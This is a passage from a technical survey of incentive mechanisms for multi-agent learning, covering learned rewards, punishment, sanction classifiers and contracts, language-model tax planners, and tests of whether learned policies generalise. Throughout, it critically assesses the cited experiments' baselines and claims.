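The first term is the reward that agent i gets from the environment in the new episode. The second penalizes it for the reward it gave the others in the first episode, where p^j_t is the amount it gave agent j at step t and α weights the penalty. The gradient passes through the recipients' updates, as in MetaGrad, but each agent here pursues its own reward instead of the group's welfare.

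In two-player Escape Room, if the rewards agent A gives agent B lead B to pull the lever more often, A gets through the door more often in the new episode, and A's incentive function learns to keep giving them. The penalty for giving rewards applies only when training the incentive function. If it also applied when training A's policy, A could learn to avoid the door simply because it tends to give rewards on the way there.

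LIO can also sustain cooperation where a gift action can't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and a player always gains 1 by defecting. Each agent therefore has to give the other a reward of more than 1 for cooperating. An agent that gave less would gain at first, but the other agent would cooperate less after the next update, and the incentive function is trained to account for this. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation when they follow exact gradients. With gradients estimated from play, the agents came close to the best joint reward of −2.

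In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best totals with both two and three players, over 20 runs each. All agents start with the same abilities, and training determines who pulls the lever and who leaves. At the end of training, the agents at the lever still receive incentive rewards, while the one at the door receives almost none.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave ordinary policy-gradient learners a gift action, with fixed gifts of 1.1, 1.5 or 2, or any amount up to 2. These agents sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs. Results varied widely for LOLA agents with the same gift actions too, even though LOLA also anticipates how an opponent will learn. Yang and colleagues attribute LIO's advantage over LOLA to keeping payments separate from actions and measuring the payments' effect after the recipient has updated.

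The Cleanup experiments used only two agents and five runs. One LIO agent learned to clean the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a single controller trained to maximize joint reward, on both 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 maps. Actor-critic agents, with or without a gift action, learned to clean but then competed for the apples. Inequality-averse agents also collected less than LIO agents.

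Yang and colleagues tested the learned incentive function on scripted agents. At three checkpoints up to episode 35,000, the harvester gave much more reward to an agent that cleared waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed, although it later began to reward misses too. The division of labor sometimes lapsed, as when the cleaner in one experiment stopped cleaning for a while around episode 30,000. The agents never entirely stop exploring, so they can receive rewards for the wrong actions and change their behavior.

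Five runs by LIO's inventors aren't enough to establish how reliable it is, since Hua and colleagues got a poor result with it on a 7 × 7 map.

The standard version of LIO gives every agent access to the others' policy parameters and gradients. In the decentralized version, each agent models the others' policies from the actions it has observed, then uses those models to simulate their next updates. This version solved both versions of Escape Room, but more slowly. It still requires access to the other agents' observations and rewards, and knowledge that they learn by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent needs this information anyway to reward others sensibly. The rival car companies that Vinitsky and colleagues describe would have to share information they want to keep private.

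Recipients can't refuse a reward in LIO, and an agent that looks only one update ahead may stop giving rewards before they have had a measurable effect. LIO's good results come from groups where every agent uses it. When its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an ordinary learner, a LIO agent rewards the partner for cooperating but defects itself.

### Who pays for punishment

LIO agents must keep rewarding good behavior for as long as they want it to continue. Fines are rarely needed once everyone behaves, as with Baumann's planner, but without a planner an agent must impose them. Punishing takes effort and may invite retaliation, while the whole group benefits, so each agent would prefer that another do it. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

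Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct and third-party punishment among five agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent has separate networks for playing, punishing and, in some versions, choosing partners. After each round, an agent can punish its own partner (direct punishment) or an agent from a game it took no part in (third-party punishment). Some groups have only one kind of punishment, and some have both.

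Punishing another agent lowers the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target defected, the punisher also gets a bonus of 7 in one scheme and 12 in the other, which comes from outside the game.

| Punishment | Punisher | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a defector, bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Of a defector, bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Of a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

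With the bonus of 7, the agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed in every version. Agents could build a good reputation by punishing defectors, and in some versions others could then choose them as partners, but this wasn't enough to make up for the loss of 3. With the bonus of 12, all groups learned to cooperate.

So punishment worked only when it was profitable in itself. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the bonus to a right to seize a wrongdoer's property, but the bonus is 12 and the target loses only 3, so at least 9 must come from elsewhere. The environment also determines who deserves punishment, so the agents rely on an outside authority both to define the rule they enforce and to reward them for enforcing it.

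The groups with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most and learned fastest, but had the lowest total reward. Those with third-party punishment alone came second in cooperation and learning speed. Direct punishment alone led to slightly less cooperation but the highest total reward, especially when agents chose their partners.

The reason is that cooperators in the groups with third-party punishment continued to be punished, losing 13 each time. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly in these groups that the agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Under direct punishment, the agents defected for a long time and often punished cooperators during that period. But there were many defectors whom it was profitable to punish, and after about episode 140 the agents quickly learned to punish only them. Cooperation rose sharply around episode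 350, and by episode 475 punishment had fallen to the lowest level of any group.

The ranking by total reward depends on how much reward each punishment takes away. If punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 1 instead of 10, mistakes would lower the total far less, and the third-party groups might well have ranked higher. The groups also had different information. Agents with third-party punishment could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, because earlier tests had shown that this helped them, but agents with only direct punishment could not.

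Agents in every group learned to choose cooperators as partners almost all the time. Under direct punishment, partner choice raised cooperation a little and removed the small cycles of defection and punishment that otherwise continued late in training. In the groups with third-party punishment, it slowed learning slightly.

### Learning a rule from public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues removed the authority that decides who deserves punishment. All their agents can see a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has another in range of its punishing beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent is seeing.

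The agent then gets an additional internal reward. It gains α if it punishes when the classifier gives at least a 50% chance that others would, and loses β if it punishes when the chance is lower. In the main experiments, β is twice α. If the agent doesn't punish, its internal reward is zero. This reward takes the place of Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus, so the designer has again made enforcement worthwhile. An owner who removed this reward from their own agent would save the time the agent spends punishing and still benefit from the order that the others maintain.

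Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games where the group must agree on what to do and share the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berries as red, green or blue, and each color grows faster the larger its share of the field. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colors, and the other half get twice as much from green berries. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, where apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one type.

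Agents change color according to the work they last did and usually turn gray when they eat, so free riders are easy to recognize. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the agent for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10.

On average, groups with the classifier earned more than groups of ordinary learners in both games, over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game. The totals include penalties from being punished but not the internal reward. In the berry game, the leading color took up more than half the field on average. The amount of punishment stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gains came from punishing different behavior. In ordinary groups, agents also use the beam to get rid of competitors for food.

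But the rule a group settles on depends on chance events early in training. In some runs the agents planted mostly blue berries, which nobody prefers. A field of red berries would double the reward per berry for half the agents and leave the other half no worse off. Yet one agent can't change the rule alone. If growth is proportional to a color's share of the field, and the field is 90% blue and 5% red, a blue patch grows back 18 times as fast as a red one. An agent that replants in red therefore gives up a lot of food, and agents whose classifiers have learned to disapprove of red punish it.

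Punishment can sustain almost any rule in this way, even a useless one, as long as an agent loses more than it gains by breaking the rule and someone has a reason to punish it.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that even a useless rule can help a group learn. Their agents forage for berries, and one kind is poisonous. The poison acts only after a delay, so the agents have trouble connecting the harm to its cause. A taboo on the poisonous berry helps because punishment for eating it comes much sooner than the illness. When the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, agents learned more quickly and reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and the group did better in the middle stages of training.

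The later version of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), explains that a pointless rule can be beneficial because it helps agents learn how to enforce and obey rules in general. This fits Dasgupta and Musolesi's finding that agents who see few violations are slow to learn whom to punish.

The experiment doesn't show that pointless rules help solve social dilemmas. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that berries are abundant in this world, so an agent's interest in eating well never conflicts with the group's. Köster and colleagues also set the taboos themselves, whereas the blue fields in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment arose from learning and left the group worse off than it could have been.

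A learned rule may not last if the classifier keeps training. Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue in the pollution game, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop breaking the rule, the classifier gets no new examples of violations and may lose the ability to recognize them. Another is that agents may continue to punish cooperators at random, and the classifier then learns to treat this punishment as correct.

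The other tests showed smaller effects. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the full public record. Setting both α and β to 0.9 reduced the group's return slightly.

### Agreeing on transfers in advance

When an agent acts, it can't be sure that a gift or punishment will follow. A contract removes this uncertainty. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) add a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on their actions. If every agent accepts it, the rule applies for the whole game. Otherwise, they play without a contract.

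Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the LIO experiments, with a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5:

| Own move | Other's move | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

Under the contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both players expect −1 if they sign and −2 if they don't, so both have reason to sign. A promise to act in a certain way would be less flexible than the contract. In Cleanup, a selfish agent would not promise to clean the river for nothing, but it may well accept payment for each piece of waste it clears.

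Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onward. In the proof, the other agents reject any contract that gives them less than they would get without one, so the proposer can keep at most the best possible total minus those amounts. Since the amounts don't depend on its offer, the proposer, like the principal in Helou's mechanism, does best by maximizing the total.

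By the same logic, the proposer keeps the entire gain. In the example, it could demand a fee of 1 for signing. The other player would then get −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 0. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers where fairness matters, though this may reduce total reward. Letting several agents propose contracts isn't a reliable fix, because the theorem then no longer holds. An agent may use its own contract to steer the game toward a state where it can demand more in the next contract.

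The theorem also assumes that everyone sees the full state and that contracts can cover any combination of state and actions. Transfers may have to be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward possible in one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is a hundred times R_max.

The strongest assumption is that contracts are enforced automatically. An agent can still defect after signing one, but it can't avoid the agreed change to its reward, because the environment applies it. Something outside the group must therefore observe what the agents do and move reward between them. This enforcer needs much of the information and authority that a planner has, though it doesn't need to know what is good for the group. Agents with different owners would also have to trust it.

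Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs each. In each game they wrote the contract themselves and let the agents choose only one number. In Cleanup, the number is the payment, up to 0.2, that an agent receives for each piece of waste it clears, and the other agents split the cost equally. In Harvest, it is a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple that has fewer than four other apples nearby.

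In their Public Goods game, each of N agents invests between 0 and 1, and the group shares 1.2 times the total investment equally. With eight agents, investing 1 returns 0.15 to the investor, a loss of 0.85. The contract charges each agent θ for every unit it doesn't invest, so any θ above 0.85 makes full investment worthwhile. With two agents, a θ above 0.4 is enough.

Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning found good contracts in the simpler games but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent can't tell a good contract from a bad one until the group has learned how to play under each. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts. They then stop changing how they play and learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

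Requiring unanimity makes the second phase harder. If each of seven other agents accepts a good offer 90% of the time, all seven accept it only 48% of the time. During training, the method therefore bases acceptance on just two of the other agents, chosen at random.

With this procedure, contracts achieved the highest possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma for all three group sizes. In Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game in which cars must let an ambulance through, they did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and often much better. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much room that ordinary selfish learners did best. A controller that chooses every action could in principle match any result, so where contracts beat the single controller, it had failed to find the best policy. Agents that could only make gifts did worse than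 agents with contracts in every game except two-agent Harvest.

These results show that agents can learn to set and accept the size of a reward transfer once someone has specified which behavior it applies to. LIO's incentive function had to learn from images that clearing waste was worth rewarding. The agents in the contract experiments instead received the positions of the nearest apple and piece of waste, and a contract that already referred to cleaning.

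### Information, stability and group size

The schemes differ considerably in what they require and how long their effects last.

| Scheme | Information needed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gift action | Only the agent's own observations | Giving dies out; the benefit in Harvest came during training |
| LIO | Others' policies and how they learn, or enough data to estimate them | Close to the best total, with occasional lapses; payments must continue |
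| Direct or third-party punishment | The players' last moves, and an authority that labels defectors | Lasts while punishing defectors is profitable |
| Public sanctions | A shared record of sanctions and what led to them | Return falls if the classifier never stops learning |
| Contracts | The terms for the agents, and everyone's relevant actions for the enforcer | Binding for the whole game once all agree |

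Most of the groups were small. Yang and colleagues ran LIO with two agents in Cleanup and up to five in Escape Room. The contract experiments used up to eight agents, the gifting experiments up to ten, and the taboo experiments up to twelve. Dasgupta and Musolesi found similar behavior when they varied the size of their groups. They also cite earlier work in which third-party punishment produced cooperation among up to 128 simple learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

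Decentralized LIO would be hard to run with 128 agents because each agent models every other agent. Five agents need 20 models in total, and 128 would need 16,256. A public record of sanctions avoids this because each agent needs only one classifier, regardless of how many agents there are.

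## Using language models as planners and as taxed agents

In the experiments so far, planners and agents start untrained and learn by adjusting the weights of their own neural networks, often over millions of steps. A large language model can play either role without this training. Its weights stay fixed, and it learns through in-context learning, using a prompt that lists the tax rates tried so far and the results of each.

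A language model also uses what it learned from its training text, for instance that people tend to overuse a resource when it is free. This can reduce the number of trials a planner needs. It can be a problem when the model plays a taxpayer, because the model may imitate what people say about taxes regardless of its payoffs in the simulation.

### Replacing only the planner

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) keeps reinforcement learners as the agents and replaces only the planner with a language model, either GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash. The planner receives a description of the game and a list of earlier incentive schemes with their scores, then proposes the next scheme. The agents adapt to each scheme for a number of episodes before the planner receives that scheme's score.

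The experiments used three games. In a seven-agent Harvest, the planner sets three tax rates on apples, and an agent's rate depends on how many apples it has collected in the last ten steps. In a seven-agent Cleanup, where an agent loses 1 reward for cleaning and gains only 0.1 for an apple, the planner sets one incentive for harvesting, one for cleaning and one for everything else. The third game is a five-player Escape Room with three levers, only one of which works in any episode.

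The table gives the final scores and, in brackets, roughly how many schemes each planner tried before settling, calculated from the reported game steps. The ε-greedy bandit is a simple learner that mostly repeats the best scheme so far and occasionally tries a random one.

| Planner | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (12) | 35.6 (30) | 25.3 (6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (17) | 39.2 (30) | 24.4 (7) |
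| AI Economist | 44.7 (984) | 43.9 (822) | 23.5 (1,010) |
| ε-greedy bandit | 44.0 (587) | 38.2 (668) | 24.0 (968) |
| MetaGrad | 16.5 (never settled) | 16.4 (never settled) | 2.5 (never settled) |

The language models needed far fewer trials and finished clearly behind the AI Economist only in Cleanup. MetaGrad's scores are hard to compare with the others because its agents had only one episode to adapt to each scheme.

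Much of the advantage comes from the description of the game. When Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the description and asked the models to maximize an unspecified function, performance fell in all three games. But prior knowledge can also limit the results. In Cleanup, the AI Economist raised the payment for cleaning to about 2.75, while Gemini stopped at about 2. The models tended to avoid extreme values, especially for an action that doesn't directly raise the planner's score. They also tended to make small changes to earlier schemes, and so got stuck near mediocre ones.

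The games may also have been too easy for the older planners' more complex methods to help. Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes in Gather-Trade-Build with constants, and its performance didn't change. The same was true of MetaGrad in Escape Room. A fixed set of rates is evidently good enough in these environments, and language models are well suited to finding a few good numbers.

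### The LLM Economist

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the planner and the taxpayers. Its main experiments have 100 workers and run entirely on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Each worker has a persona and a fixed skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. For example, one worker is a 32-year-old startup founder who works over 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who regards taxes as a civic duty.

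At each step, a worker sees its income, tax rate, rebate and recent history, then chooses how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100. Its income is its skill times its hours. Once per tax year, the planner sees the distribution of incomes and utilities, along with the best tax schedules so far, and can raise or lower each of the seven bracket rates by up to 20 percentage points. All revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

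The planner maximizes the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's pre-tax income. In one version, utility depends only on income and hours, as in the AI Economist. In the other, which Karten and colleagues call bounded, a worker also loses a fixed amount of utility whenever the language model playing its persona outputs that the worker is dissatisfied with its taxes.

The length of the tax year made a large difference:

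| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Welfare, as a share of the reference optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Karten and colleagues attribute this to the time workers need to adjust to new rates, about 120 steps. The planner had almost as many tax years in the first run (39) as in the fourth (47), but the workers had only a twentieth as many steps in total. Runs of equal length would show whether workers need a longer tax year or just more experience.

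The planner's prompt contains one instruction to explore different rates and another to settle on the best ones, which together serve the same purpose as the AI Economist's shrinking entropy bonus. With both instructions, welfare reached 84.9% of the optimum. It fell to 77.9% without the instruction to explore and to 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

In an appendix, Karten and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%, compared with 90% for Llama. They describe swapping the model used in the simulation, which would change both the workers and the planner, so the gain could come from either.

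#### Did it beat the Saez tax?

In the abstract, Karten and colleagues claim that their planner improves welfare relative to the Saez solution, while in the introduction they claim only similar welfare. Their results put it below the Saez tax in both tests. With seven brackets and bounded workers, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, and the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. With three brackets and workers who care only about income and hours, the Saez tax also came out ahead. (These percentages have the same weakness as the AI Economist's 8%, since utility has no natural zero.)

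They also describe the Saez baseline in two different ways. According to the setup, they estimate the elasticity by regression and apply the formula once, at the start. That would make it a weak baseline, because elasticity changes with the tax rates. According to the results, they instead get the Saez schedule by adjusting the planner's final schedule. In the seven-bracket case, they do this with a grid search that keeps the best schedule it finds and doesn't use the formula.

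A search that starts from the planner's solution and keeps any improvement will almost certainly beat that solution, so the seven-bracket result mainly shows that a schedule about a tenth better existed nearby. It doesn't show how the planner would compare with an independently derived Saez tax, the comparison Zheng and colleagues made.

#### Letting workers vote

In another variant, the workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner or replace it. Each candidate publishes a tax plan and its reasoning. One candidate reasoned that lower rates in the middle brackets would win over founders, and that teachers wouldn't object to a small increase at the top.

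Karten and colleagues show two runs. With three workers, two of them kept voting each other into office and held their utility at about 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good tax schedule came in and drifted when a bad one did. They write that this turnover can outperform a fixed optimal tax. Frequent replacement protects against a planner that gets stuck, but two runs are too few to show that voting is better on average.

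### TaxAgent

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models for both the planner and the taxed households, with 50 households over 120 simulated months. Each household's prompt gives a name, age, city and job, followed by expected income, tax rates, prices, savings and the interest rate. The household replies with two numbers between 0 and 1, its willingness to work and the share of its money it will spend. Wages and prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when it doesn't.

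The planner receives everyone's income and wealth, past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. Wang and colleagues prompt it for rates that would build the society "that you consider best for society", without specifying how to weigh this information. They then score the result by multiplying equality by productivity, both based on household wealth.

Wang and colleagues compared the language-model planner with a Saez tax, the US federal schedule and no tax. All three taxes did about equally well for the first 40 months. The planner then pulled ahead and stayed ahead, with equality between 0.6 and 0.75. Unemployment was 2 to 5% under all three taxes and over 10% without tax. Inflation under the planner was about 8%, higher than under the Saez tax. Swapping the planner's model from Qwen-Turbo to Qwen-Max or GPT-4o gave similar results, although with GPT-4o the score slipped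 after month 100. They show the scores only as curves.

The Saez baseline is doubtful here too, because the general formula printed in the appendix gives higher rates when incomes respond more strongly to tax, the opposite of what Saez derived. If the simulation used that version, the planner was compared with a different tax, and the results don't show that it beat Saez's.

The planner's tax rates also look like ones a person might choose for a progressive tax. In the sample prompt, its first change to the federal schedule set rates of 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45%. The reinforcement-learning planner in Gather-Trade-Build produced a much less conventional schedule, with its highest rates in the middle.

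### Sanctions and transfers

Other experiments put language models in social dilemmas and add payments, fines or contracts. A language model reads the rules as text, so the same model can play under different rules, whereas a reinforcement learner usually has to be built for one set. *CoopEval* (2026) uses this flexibility to compare four families of cooperation mechanisms on six models and four dilemmas.

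*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests five mechanisms on six models in 1,535 games. Without a mechanism, the models scored 0.62 on average for choosing what is best for the group and 0.44 for playing an equilibrium. All five mechanisms raised the first score, by amounts ranging from 0.03 with contracts to 0.31 with a mediator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best across the mechanisms, at 0.91, followed by GPT-5 Mini at 0.84 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.82.

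Payments lowered the equilibrium score by 0.05, and penalties lowered it by 0.02. If the score is based on the equilibria of the original game, a drop would be a good sign, because a payment that works should draw players away from them. If the score already takes the payments into account, the models were responding to something other than their payoffs.

The weak result for contracts contrasts with the reinforcement-learning experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, where contracts produced full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models may still favor contracts when given a choice. In an earlier experiment described in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), one model picks a contract and another decides how much effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behavior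 closer to equilibrium.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), language models contributed less to a public good when they could punish each other. Qwen 2.5 models played a public-goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so a player lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed. Allowing punishment lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's contributions by about 12.

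One possible reason is that the models hardly reacted to events within the game, so a fine did little to change their next move. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, and they didn't stop contributing in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last. They did respond to the type of game, cooperating more when it had no fixed end.

Qwen 2.5 is an old family of models, and Teo tested only versions with up to 32 billion parameters. Models that reason at length before answering may behave differently, though not necessarily better for the group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players choose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. The paper finds that reasoning models become free riders. Punishing another player uses up one of the punisher's tokens, so careful reasoning about one's own payoff favors leaving enforcement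 to others.

A designer may also struggle to set the right size for a penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs penalties for language models that sell in online marketplaces, notes that a rule tuned against a perfectly rational seller may not change what a model does when its behavior depends on its prompt. The platform also can't observe dishonesty directly and has to rely on complaints, which are noisy and biased.

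### One model designing for another

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses one language model to change another's instructions without changing the payoffs. The second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a program that controls all the agents in a game. The first, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the material the second works from, including its prompt, the feedback it gets on earlier programs and its library of helper functions. Opus then runs the result and keeps only the changes that raise a chosen welfare score.

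The table shows the averages for Cleanup with ten agents, where cleaning costs 1. Gallego ran each optimized setup twice.

| Model writing the program | Objective for Opus | Total reward per step | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (original setup) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
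| Sonnet 4.6 | None (original setup) | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Opus steered the second model toward fixed roles when the objective was total reward, with some agents always cleaning and losing reward. When the objective was the worst-off agent's reward, Opus added a fairness rule in all four runs, usually a rota in which agents take turns cleaning. It never added one when optimizing total reward, although its own instructions were otherwise the same and didn't mention rotas. With Gemini, the rota reduced total reward by only about 1%.

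As Gallego acknowledges, this solves a scheduling problem, because one program controls every agent and none can refuse its turn. A self-interested agent that lost 211 by cleaning would stop. A planner would have to reward it to keep it at the river, but Opus couldn't change the rewards.

### Incentives or personas

A tax simulation is useful only if the taxpayers respond to the tax. TaxAgent gives households no utility formula and no penalty for working, so a household that wanted only money would always work. Any effect of taxes on work therefore comes from how the language model represents such a person's feelings. Households worked least when they paid no tax, which is the reverse of the usual effect. In the AI Economist, for example, productivity was highest without tax. Falling wages in the untaxed economy may explain the difference, but one can't tell from the households' answers.

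The LLM Economist gives its workers a formula, but its prompts also include some of the reasoning. In one example, the program tells a worker that its utility fell when it worked less, so its hours are too low and need to rise above 10. A worker that follows this advice will respond sensibly to taxes without understanding them. In the bounded version, the persona's opinion of the tax is also part of the welfare score, so the planner can raise the score by setting rates that personas such as the founder or the teacher approve of, even if nobody works more.

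*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) compares the effects of personas and payoffs on agents' choices. Four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. The payoffs favor pollution in 12 scenarios and going green in the other 41. The researchers vary whether the agents have personas and whether they see the full payoff table.

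With personas, the agents almost never settled on polluting in the 12 scenarios where it was advantageous, even when given the table. With the table and no personas, two Qwen models settled on polluting 65 to 90% of the time, but Mistral-7B and Llama-8B still did not. Llama-8B hardly changed its behavior under any condition, which is a bad sign for the LLM Economist, whose workers are personas on a Llama model of the same size.

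Even the Qwen models may not have been basing their choices on the payoffs. In the 41 green scenarios, removing the personas and showing the table cut Qwen-32B's share of equilibrium outcomes from 96.1% to 16.6%, even though the table favored going green. A model that used the table to maximize its own payoff would have done well in both kinds of scenario. Manoranjan and Gaikwad told agents without a persona only to act strategically, which may have led Qwen to make whichever choice sounded selfish.

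However, personas don't always determine how models behave. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) raises and lowers the stakes of a Prisoner's Dilemma without changing its structure, and reports that models respond rationally to these incentives. The language of the prompt also shifted the models' strategies in these experiments. Claude remained cooperative even with a selfish persona, so a model's defaults can evidently override its persona as well as its payoffs.

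Newer models seem to have strong defaults too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) finds that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of twelve models either cooperates far more than people do or never cooperates. A simple learner that repeats actions that have scored well so far cooperates in 42% of rounds, which is within the human range.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, in a game where a group must raise a set sum or risk losing its remaining money. If reaching the target costs each player half its money, it pays only when the probability of losing everything after a failure is above 50%. A model that responds to incentives should therefore contribute when the risk is high and stop when it is low. The experiments vary this risk and also place a model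 with five scripted partners to test whether it reacts to what they do. The models cooperated without adapting, as the title indicates.

The same approach would work for taxes. One test is to change the payoff but keep the wording, for example by doubling a tax rate while the persona stays the same. Another is to change the wording but keep the payoff, as Teo does by giving one sanction four labels. A worker that responds to incentives should react to the first change and ignore the second.

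The strictest test uses an economy where the right answer is known, such as the one-step economy in which Zheng and colleagues checked their planner. In that economy, a founder and a teacher with the same wage should cut their hours by the same known amount when the tax rate rises. Karten and colleagues could run this test on their own workers if they removed the prompt's instructions about which way to change hours.

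## Testing whether a learned policy works outside its training run

A planner's final training score measures how well it did in one economy, with the agents that learned alongside it. To find out whether its policy works elsewhere, a designer has to change these conditions one at a time and measure welfare again. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Most of them freeze the policy, so it no longer learns.

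| Test | What changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated seeds | Only the random numbers used in training | Runs end with different policies, or some collapse |
| Strong baselines | The policies the planner has to beat | A well-tuned formula or a fixed set of rates does as well |
| Fresh agents | New agents learn from scratch under the frozen policy | Welfare falls below the training score |
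| Different agents | The agents' learning rule or preferences | The policy loses its lead |
| Larger populations | The number of agents | The lead shrinks as agents join |
| Human players | People replace the agents | People work, cooperate or vote differently from the agents |

### Similar schedules across seeds

A random seed determines the chance events of a training run, such as the network's initial weights and where wood and stone appear. Some planners fail when training is repeated with a different seed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved Escape Room in only one of eight runs. An economy can also have several stable outcomes. Rawat reports that the model of Curry and colleagues (2022) has multiple, qualitatively different approximate equilibria when an export market is added.

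To check for an approximate equilibrium, researchers freeze all agents but one and train that one to do better. The less it gains, the closer the agents are to equilibrium. An imperfectly trained challenger misses some of the possible gain, so the true distance may be larger than the measured one. (Rawat describes the measured values as upper bounds, which gets this the wrong way round.)

The AI Economist learns similar tax schedules when training is repeated with different seeds. Zheng and colleagues compared the schedules from every pair of runs across 12 settings, each combining one of six scenarios with one of two objectives. They measured the L2 distance between the tax rates, which is normally the square root of the summed squared differences. The median distance was 0.15 for two runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. If the gap were the same in all seven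 brackets, these distances would correspond to about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket.

A pair of runs from different settings was farther apart than a pair from the same setting 98% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the 3,160 pairs as independent, although they come from only 80 runs.

Similar tax schedules across seeds show that training is repeatable, but the policy may still not transfer. All the runs in a setting share the same map, skills, utility function, learning algorithm and staged introduction of taxes. If one of these leads the planner to a bad schedule, it will probably do so with every seed. MetaGrad, for example, taxed skilled agents too heavily early in one run. If ten runs were stopped at such a point, their taxes might be nearly identical and all far too high.

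The distance of 0.57 is, if anything, evidence that a schedule learned in one setting may not suit another. But it doesn't measure the loss in welfare, because two schedules can differ by 50 points in a bracket that no agent's income reaches without affecting anyone. A direct test would impose the schedule from one scenario on the other five and compare the results with those of the schedules learned there. The main text of the AI Economist paper doesn't report such a test.

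### Baselines and simpler policies

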